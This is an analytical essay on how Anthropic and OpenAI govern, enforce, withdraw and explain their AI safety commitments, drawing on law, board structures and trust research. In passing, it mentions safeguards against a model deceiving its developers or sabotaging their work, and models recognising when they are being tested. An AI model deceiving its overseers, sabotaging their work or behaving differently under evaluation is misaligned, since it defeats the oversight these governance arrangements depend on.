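| Anthropic's board | Directors, most of them elected by the Trust | Approve or reject certain Risk Reports, replace the chief executive |
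| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Elect and remove most directors, approve or reject the same reports |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several departments | Recommend safeguards to senior management |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | Oversee management's safety decisions, delay a release |

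Under version 3.0 of the RSP, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk. Management therefore needs their approval if it argues that rivals' models are just as dangerous as its own, but not if it argues that its own model is safe. This gives managers who want to avoid a vote a reason to report a low risk, which is the kind of pressure the new policy was meant to remove. Williams and Freund suggest a trigger that would be harder to avoid, requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level.

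The policy also lets ordinary employees check management to some extent. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, so people who worked on a model can see whether the report describes it accurately. An outside reviewer examines a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic judges that it has heavily redacted the public version.

The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to offer shares to the public, says that the Trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors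 willing to do so.

The Trust may also be weaker than it looks. thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can overrule it if they vote together. Employees will vote on such matters through special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Trust is therefore well protected against outside investors who want faster releases, but less so against founders who want to drop a pledge and have persuaded most employees to agree.

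thezvi's other criticism is that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise. A drug executive does have useful experience, because drug companies regularly abandon expensive products when the safety evidence is poor. But he would still depend on Anthropic's staff or an outside evaluator to tell him whether a test of a model was any good.

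At OpenAI, managers have more formal control over the first decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he was helping to judge decisions he had made as chief executive. Fortune (2024) observed that his role could attract scrutiny. Three of the directors on the committee didn't work for OpenAI, so the security consultant John Bambenek overstated the problem when he warned of an echo chamber with no outsiders in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024).

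OpenAI answered part of the criticism that September, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) states that the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. In October 2025, OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware assurances about the committee's powers when they allowed the company to restructure, which would make it harder for management to abolish the committee quietly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that management wanted.

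### The lesson of OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had clear authority to do this because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

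A law firm's review later attributed the board's decision to fire Altman to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The board did not fire him for breaking a particular pledge, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have reliably checked whether OpenAI was keeping its safety pledges, whatever powers they had.

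The directors' biggest practical mistake was explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess, while their jobs and savings were at risk. Directors who think management is about to break a pledge should collect the evidence in writing and find out which senior staff agree with them before they act. They should also ask for something narrower than a dismissal if that would be enough, because staff are much less likely to revolt over a six-week delay to one model than over the sudden loss of their chief executive.

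A narrow request has the disadvantage of warning management that the board is unhappy and giving it time to organise support. And if the chief executive is misleading the directors, a delay won't solve the problem. But the crisis shows that a board's legal power can have little effect when staff and investors both side with management. At Anthropic, the founders and staff may be able to overrule the Trust through a vote, so they might not need to threaten to resign in a similar confrontation.

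### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, led the team with Jan Leike.

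Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that management had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Its sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the final year. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

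The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it would secure later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI reportedly fell short even though the pledge was becoming easier to keep as its computing power grew.

Almost nobody could enforce the pledge. Sutskever and Leike ran the team, but they did not control how OpenAI divided its chips. Sutskever lost his board seat after the November crisis. No law required OpenAI to keep the pledge, and customers could not see which researchers were using which chips. The board could have demanded regular figures on chip use, but there is no public sign that it did.

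Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI Creates AI Safety Committee After Criticism* reports that the company formed the Safety and Security Committee soon afterwards. The resignations made the shortfall public and may have contributed to the committee's creation, but they did not get the team more computing power.

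A company that wants its staff to believe such a promise should state it as a number of chip-hours per quarter, send the usage records to a named director, and let the team's leader publish them. Anthropic has disclosed a figure of this kind, though without promising to maintain it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. That can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of a different total. But if Anthropic published the figure every quarter, outsiders would notice when it fell.

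### Resignation and public dissent

David Robinson left OpenAI in the last week of September 2026, after three and a half years. He had written safety reports for its major launches and helped oversee the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, public in early October, he called the company's culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models improve.

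Robinson considered staying at OpenAI to fight for changes to its staffing and culture. According to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he found that he and his colleagues were so busy with current models that they had little time for anything more fundamental. He concluded that AI companies also need outside pressure. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safety practices and could stop training or delay a launch when necessary. It had recently done both, which makes the reply somewhat more credible, but the reply doesn't address Robinson's claim that staff were too busy to fix the underlying problems.

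Robinson's resignation is useful evidence because he had worked on the documents outsiders rely on, and leaving gave him more freedom to criticise them. But OpenAI also lost someone who might have objected to a weak safety report before publication. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems among the others who left in 2026. It doesn't give their reasons, so their departures can't be counted as protests. Still, a company that loses many of its cautious employees may become less careful, even if each decision to leave was reasonable.

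One resignation rarely costs a company enough to change its decision. If the invented company loses $20m whenever a senior researcher leaves, it would take 28 extra resignations to offset the $560m it saves by withdrawing its pledge instead of waiting. Staff can have much more influence if they jointly threaten to leave before the company decides. A joint threat by OpenAI's employees in 2023 helped to restore a chief executive, and employees could use the same method to protect a pledge.

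Companies can also discourage dissent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Anthropic had put similar restrictions in some of its severance agreements. Both companies backed down after the terms became public.

Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. A company needs to protect some secrets, but dismissals like these may make other employees afraid to report a broken pledge. Companies could reduce this fear by telling staff in advance which outside bodies they can contact and what they can disclose.

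### When the law turns a pledge into a duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company writes most of the content, but once it has published the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

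A $1m fine would barely affect the decision of the invented company, which would save $2,000m by not waiting for its safeguards. The law may deter a breach more by making it easier to discover. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who work on such risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. If those rules raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, the expected reputational cost of a silent breach would rise from $720m to $2,160m, and waiting would be cheaper. The protection doesn't clearly cover an employee who gives documents to a private safety group, as OpenAI accused its three researchers of doing.

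SB 53 doesn't stop a company from loosening its framework, but the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law punishes a company for silently breaking a pledge but mostly permits it to withdraw the pledge openly, which encourages a company that won't keep a pledge to admit it.

European law allows much larger fines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of serious harm across society. Companies can show how they will comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to writing and implementing a safety framework. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $50bn in revenue, the maximum is $1.5bn. For the invented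 company, a fine of that size would make silently breaking the pledge more expensive than waiting if the chance of discovery was above 39%, compared with 56% without the fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project made one of the first public allegations under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it was treating as a High cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

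OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both a High cybersecurity rating and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

The ambiguity may be accidental, and OpenAI may have applied the clause as intended. But the company knew before the release that it was about to use the High rating for the first time, so it had an obvious occasion to read and clarify the clause. If ambiguity is a good defence, companies have a reason to write vaguely under SB 53. A regulator could reduce that problem by interpreting an unclear clause as a reasonable reader would have when the company published it. Courts often do something similar with contracts, interpreting unclear wording against the party that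 wrote it.

### Separate documents for promises and legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a framework for legal compliance separate from their better-known safety policies. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

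A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary document may not have violated its duty to follow its legal framework. But if Anthropic claimed to be following the RSP when it wasn't, the claim could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Keeping the two documents separate therefore protects a company more if it honestly fails to keep a promise than if it lies about keeping it.

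There is a reasonable case for putting a company's voluntary safety commitments and its legally binding ones in separate documents. The company can try a demanding safety practice without risking a fine if it proves unworkable, and regulators get a shorter document that is easier to enforce. But a customer or recruit may read the more ambitious voluntary document and assume that it is legally binding.

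### Misleading customers and investors

General laws against deception apply even where no AI law does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for violating the settlement. A similar case against an AI company would be easiest if the company had broken a promise that directly affected customers, such as a promise to protect their data. It would be harder to show that someone chose a chatbot because its developer had promised to pause training.

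Investors have stronger rights when a company first sells shares to the public. If the registration statement contains a false claim that matters to investors, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive them. A company therefore has a strong reason to describe its safety commitments cautiously.

An investor who lost money after a safety failure would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had promised to prevent it, because the company's prospectus is full of cautions. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The company also concedes that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. Hindustan Times reports that it describes safety work as resource-intensive but gives no spending figure.

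The prospectus also makes it easier for Anthropic to keep a costly pledge. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. An investor who buys after reading this has little basis to complain if Anthropic delays a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the purpose could cause some investors to discount the stock, in which case Anthropic would raise less money from selling shares. Anthropic also warns that drifting from its mission under competitive pressure could damage its culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That risk gives the directors a commercial reason to resist such pressure.

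Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. But this duty is difficult to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over it if they hold enough stock, and in a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue under this rule unless they also own shares. Courts also defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision a sensible person could have made.

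### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less. With the earlier figures, the hypothetical company should make its pledge if the chance of needing to withdraw it is below 69%. If withdrawal also led to $500m in damages, that limit would fall to 52%.

In June 2024, Canada changed its competition law to require companies to have proper evidence for their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil-sands producers, promptly removed nearly everything from its website. Some of the claims it removed may have been misleading, so the public didn't necessarily lose anything. But the law evidently affected what the companies were willing to say, and they could remove claims much faster than they could cut their emissions.

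Anthropic may also have promised less in its prospectus than it was willing to do. thezvi read the filing as saying that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model without any industry agreement to slow down. It may have changed its mind, but a company that wanted to be free to slow down without being obliged to would probably have worded its filing just as cautiously.

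Laws like SB 53 limit this effect because they require a large developer to publish a framework, so it can't avoid liability by publishing nothing, although it can keep the contents modest. Legislators could also specify some minimum safeguards, so that a company would gain less by writing a weak framework. Liability can also make the remaining promises more valuable, since people have more reason to believe a company that could be fined for lying.

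Companies will probably make narrow promises in documents that courts can enforce, and more ambitious ones in essays and voluntary policies. For example, Amodei announced in an essay the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. A recruit or customer who depends on a promise like that should ask the company to put it in its legal framework or in a contract, and should treat a refusal as a sign of how firm the promise is.

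## Explaining a changed commitment

When a company narrows or withdraws a pledge, its explanation affects how much trust it loses. On the original figures, the invented company loses 40% of the trust at stake by withdrawing, which costs it $1,440m. If a good explanation cut the loss of trust to 30%, withdrawing would cost $1,080m, which is $360m less. The company would also have less reason to hide the change, because a silent breach would be cheaper than withdrawal only if outsiders had less than a 30% chance of noticing it.

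### Whether giving a reason helps

Most of the evidence comes from political scientists who study leaders who make threats and then back down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country invading another. Some read that the president had kept American troops out, while others read that he had threatened to send troops and then kept them out. The outcome was the same, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

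*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) describes similar experiments in which the president sometimes said that new information had changed his mind. The penalty for backing down was much smaller when he gave this explanation.

In 2015, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested in *Backing Out or Backing In?* whether this also works for a leader who promises not to act. They divided about 2,200 people into six groups and gave them versions of a story about a president. In some versions, he threatened to use force and then didn't. In others, he promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops. He lost support for breaking his word in both cases, but lost more when he abandoned a threat. Citing new information also helped in both cases, but much more after an abandoned threat, when participants rewarded him for changing course.

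A pause pledge resembles the president's promise not to send troops, since both are promises not to act. If the pattern holds for companies, a good reason will reduce disapproval less when a company breaks a pause pledge than when it fails to publish a promised document. But people may have been harder to persuade because sending troops is a serious step. A more useful finding for companies is that worry about whether people would believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval, and more of it than doubts about the president's competence did.

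A reason for backing down doesn't have to be very good to reduce the public penalty. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce it by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump. The phrase contains no new fact, and any leader could use it about any decision. A company might therefore win over casual readers with an empty justification, so a mild public reaction is poor evidence that its reasons were sound.

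### Apology, denial and deception

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials as responses to an accusation. In one experiment, participants watched a job interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the accountant hadn't known the rules, and others that the error was deliberate. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust when the accusation was about competence, and a denial restored more when it was about integrity. The usual explanation is that competent people make occasional mistakes, whereas one admitted act of dishonesty suggests that a person is dishonest.

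This gives a company a motive to describe every broken pledge as a misjudgement, even when that is false. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues let participants learn later whether the accusation was correct. When the evidence showed guilt, people who had apologised did better than people who had denied it. A company should expect such evidence to emerge from its emails, board minutes and former employees.

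In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had participants play several rounds of a game in which they could pass money to a partner, the money grew, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner's behaviour. When the partner kept the money at first and then behaved well, trust recovered. When the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise to change and a run of good behaviour. A promise to change sped up the recovery, but it worked less well after a lie.

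The same logic applies to a false explanation for withdrawing a pledge. Suppose the invented company would lose 30% of its trust, worth $1,080m, if it gave the true reason. A flattering but false reason would limit the loss to 25%, or $900m, if people believed it, but raise it to 80%, or $2,880m, if they discovered the lie. The false reason therefore costs less on average than the true one only if the chance of exposure is below about 9%. Few companies could be that confident of hiding the lie if dozens of their staff knew the real reason.

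### What carries over to companies

None of these experiments measured what a company loses when it changes a commitment. Participants judged a president or a job candidate in an invented situation, or played games for small sums, and they heard one clear account of events. A real company's customers may never hear about the change, while its staff may know more than the official explanation includes. A president also speaks for himself, whereas a company may explain itself through a press release, an interview and an employee's personal essay that contradict one another.

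The political findings are open to doubt too. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that people in surveys dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject. If so, a survey that describes an inconsistent leader will produce disapproval almost automatically. That would make it more likely that people would also disapprove of an inconsistent company, but less likely that their disapproval would last or change what they buy.

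*The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Snyder and Borghard, argues that such penalties rarely matter in real crises, and that when they do, the public had usually already wanted a hard line and pressed the leader to make the threat. For an AI company, the equivalent group would be the recruits and campaigners who asked for the pledge, and they probably most need a careful explanation.

A company therefore shouldn't use the sizes of these effects in its calculations. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that lying does more lasting damage than the broken promise alone, because this doesn't depend on anything specific to politics. Giving a reason probably helps companies too, though a researcher who joined because of a pledge will examine the reason more closely than a survey participant would.

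### How to explain a change

A sound explanation has six steps:

1. Quote the old promise, with its date, so that readers can compare it with what the company is doing now.
2. Say plainly that the promise no longer holds.
3. Give the reason, and say when the company learned of it. If money was part of the reason, include it.
4. Acknowledge the people who relied on the promise, and say what the company will do for them.
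5. Say what replaces the promise, or that nothing does.
6. State what would make the company restore it.

The experiments support giving a reason, offering a replacement and being honest throughout. They did not test the fourth and sixth steps, which rest on a judgement about fairness and what helps outsiders predict the company's behaviour.

The invented company might write: "In March 2025 we promised to hold back each new model until its safeguards were ready. We are withdrawing that promise. In January we learned that the safeguards for our next model would take four more months, and we are not willing to lose about $2bn in profit by waiting. Some of you joined us or signed contracts because of the promise. You can leave before the release without losing any bonus or paying any penalty. We will publish our assessment of the model's risks before releasing it. We will restore the promise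 if our two closest rivals adopt the same one."

Many readers would be angry about the $2bn, but they would know what had changed and could decide what to do about it. Saying when the reason arose also helps them judge whether it is new. A company that cites a problem it knew about when it made the promise is admitting that it made the promise carelessly or in bad faith.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

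In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A company that keeps such a promise knows the next danger threshold before its models get close to it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy, updated about a week earlier, still did not publicly define ASL-4.

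Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which turned the safety levels into sets of increasingly strict safeguards and no longer required the company to define each level in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. This answered only part of the complaint, because the 2023 promise also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is nearing a threshold, and the new policy didn't include them.

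Anthropic did not mention in its main version history that it had removed the promise. The page linked to a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked, which showed the removal. Obsolete added this detail after publishing its article. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but where only a very determined reader would find it.

Anthropic could have argued that the promise did not yet apply. It described the ASL-3 safeguards as precautionary because it had not established that the model needed them, so perhaps it had not yet "reached" ASL-3. But in the same announcement it said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 protection, and outsiders can't check that claim very well without the tests the company had promised.

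Judged by the six steps, Anthropic explained this change poorly, and the change falls somewhere between an open withdrawal and a silent breach. Anthropic did not put the old promise next to the new policy in its main list of changes, and it discussed the gap only after a reporter asked. Calling the old policy "outdated" does not explain why the company dropped the promise. Anthropic said what had replaced the old system, but not who might have relied on it or what would lead the company to restore the promise.

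Anthropic could have given a respectable reason for the change by adding a line like this to its October 2024 list of changes: "We no longer promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, because we think definitions written that early would be wrong." Few people would have objected, and the later headline about quiet backpedalling would have been much harder to justify.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process may stop careless changes, but it doesn't make changes visible to outsiders. Obsolete suggests that the company should clearly flag any change important enough to involve the Trust. This would take almost no extra work, since someone will already have described the change to the trustees.

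### Three accounts of version 3.0

Anthropic did much more to explain version 3.0 of the RSP. On 24 February 2026, it published a long post along with the new policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave interviews, and Karnofsky published a personal essay of many thousands of words that answered likely objections one by one.

The company post is weakest on the first two steps. In it, Anthropic describes the old policy's if-then structure, successes and failures, but never mentions pausing. It refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" without saying which commitments were unrealistic. Someone who read only the post could easily miss that the company had withdrawn its best-known pledge.

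Karnofsky was far more direct. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from pausing, and he accepted that Anthropic had given people the wrong impression of how firm the old policy was. But he began his essay by saying that the views were his own. The plainest admission therefore came from an employee whose words Anthropic could disown, in an essay for the most committed readers. A company should make such an admission itself, in the document most people will read.

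The three accounts also differ on what the old promise was and why Anthropic had to drop it. Kaplan, who was the officer responsible for the policy, told Transformer that the original RSP was written "in terms of unilateral commitments", while Karnofsky called those commitments "implied". Kaplan stressed that the treaty or legislation Anthropic had hoped for hadn't materialised. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main purpose of the change was to fix design flaws. Anthropic's post cited the political climate, ambiguous test results and safeguards that no company could build alone.

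These reasons are compatible, and people who work together can honestly rank them differently. But the differences matter for the third step because the reasons date from different times. Anthropic learned from experience that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The political climate became less favourable after 2023. Karnofsky, at least, already knew that state-backed thieves would be hard to stop. So new information explains part of the change, and Anthropic's explanation would have been more convincing if it had said which part.

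Some critics doubted that even the ambiguity was new information, since the thresholds had looked vague to them from the start. When one commenter asked who had proposed clearer thresholds at the time, others offered little. Noticing that a standard is vague is easier than writing a precise one, so Anthropic's surprise is believable. Anthropic could still have warned people in 2023 that the tests might give no clear answer.

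Shakeel Hashim, who interviewed Kaplan for Transformer, objected to another choice of words. Anthropic repeatedly wrote in the new policy that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate. He is right about pausing, because a company can always stop training a model. "Cannot" is fair for the strictest security measures, which probably do require a government's help. People forgive someone who tried and failed more readily than someone who decided not to try, as Kim and colleagues' work on competence and integrity would suggest. A company that writes "cannot" when it means "will not" therefore misleads readers into judging it too leniently.

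Anthropic did best on the fifth step. It described both replacements, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports, in detail and published the first of each with the announcement, so readers could judge them immediately. It did worst on the fourth step, because its post never acknowledged that anyone had relied on the pause pledge. Karnofsky wrote that he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of the pledge. It is reasonable to ask critics for examples, but Anthropic was better placed to find them. It could have asked its own employees whether the pledge had influenced their decision to join.

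On the final step, Karnofsky mentioned a private document about when he thinks Anthropic would be right to pause alone, and said he might adapt it for publication. He didn't want to make it a commitment because he doubted he could describe those circumstances precisely. The company could still have published a few examples, labelled as illustrations, so that readers could compare them with its later decisions.

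### Whether the policy was always open to revision

Anthropic ended its post by saying that the RSP "was always planned to be a living document". This is true in the sense that the company had reserved the right to amend the policy and had already done so several times. Karnofsky saw the original as a first version that would change a great deal. He said that other large projects he had worked on had become almost unrecognisable, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change.

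Habryka's account of what Anthropic employees told him is hard to reconcile with this. He says that when he pressed them about the older, disputed promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, they answered that the RSP was different because it was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. He did not hear this from Karnofsky, and he describes Karnofsky's comments to him as clear and consistent over time.

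Evan Hubinger, one of the employees whose public comments critics cite, disputes their interpretation. He says he argued that the RSP made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that those conditions would never change. Habryka replies that the conditions were never a commitment, because Anthropic's leaders could rewrite them.

Habryka's evidence is limited because he is a critic recalling private conversations, which the employees may remember differently. But he reports more than a dozen such conversations, and Anthropic itself had described the pause to the British government in similarly firm language. Many employees probably believed sincerely that the policy was binding and said so. Outsiders could therefore have ended up with a false belief without anyone lying, and the company benefited from that belief.

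Calling a policy a "living document" also doesn't settle how much of it a company may change. A tenant whose lease lets the landlord update the building's rules should expect new rules about bicycles or rubbish, but would be right to complain if the landlord used that clause to double the rent. Similarly, one critic of the new version wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments that made the policy attractive. Karnofsky's experience of other projects shows that he expected large changes, but most readers of the policy couldn't have known that.

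The claim is accurate but doesn't answer the complaint. A better version would have been: "We always said we might revise this policy. Some of us also described it as binding, and we should have corrected that." A company that wants to be able to make fundamental changes should say so when it makes the pledge, and list any parts it doesn't expect to change.

### When to announce the change

Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge before any model had forced it to either pause or break the pledge. Karnofsky would have preferred to withdraw it even earlier. He argued that a change at the last possible moment would encourage other companies to race, because they would see a developer drop its principles as soon as those principles became inconvenient. He also thought that moment might be near.

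Mowshowitz disliked the change but agreed about the notice. He thought breaking the commitments officially in February was more honest than breaking them silently later, and much better than rewriting the policy just before a release. Anthropic had come close to doing that in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it released the first model under that standard. A change made days before a launch looks like an excuse even when the reason is good. Making it earlier gives people less reason to suspect that it was made for a particular product, and gives staff and customers time to act.

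Others asked why Anthropic hadn't waited, since the safeguards might have been ready in time. A company that withdraws early definitely loses some trust to avoid a conflict that may never happen. It also gives up whatever pressure the pledge was putting on its staff. Karnofsky replied that the old policy was already doing harm every day by distorting the company's safety work and risk assessments. If he is right, waiting would have done harm too, but outsiders can't measure that harm and must rely mainly on his account of it.

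Anthropic could also have held back the new policy until it needed to use its escape clause. Karnofsky conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought that having two incompatible safety plans would confuse staff. He also expected that using the clause would not alarm anyone outside the company or prompt them to act, though some people imagined it would cause public alarm. He worried that other developers would then learn that they could drop a safety commitment without consequences once it became inconvenient. However, they could have drawn much the same lesson from the withdrawal, which also had few visible consequences for Anthropic's business. His argument for acting early is stronger when it rests on honesty towards the people relying on the pledge than when it rests on the example set for rivals.

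The timing within February was less fortunate, because Anthropic announced the change three days before the Pentagon's deadline, in a week when that dispute dominated the news about the company. Transformer described the policy change as buried among the other stories. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the announcement to avoid attention, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. But a company that wants people to notice an announcement can usually wait a week, and waiting would have removed the suspicion.

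Anthropic also gave no public notice of the change. The new policy took effect the day it was announced, although Karnofsky had collected private feedback on earlier drafts. Since no release depended on the change, the company could have published the draft 60 days in advance and invited comments. Employees who had joined because of the pause pledge could then have objected before the board voted, and Anthropic might have found the specific examples of reliance that Karnofsky said he hadn't seen.
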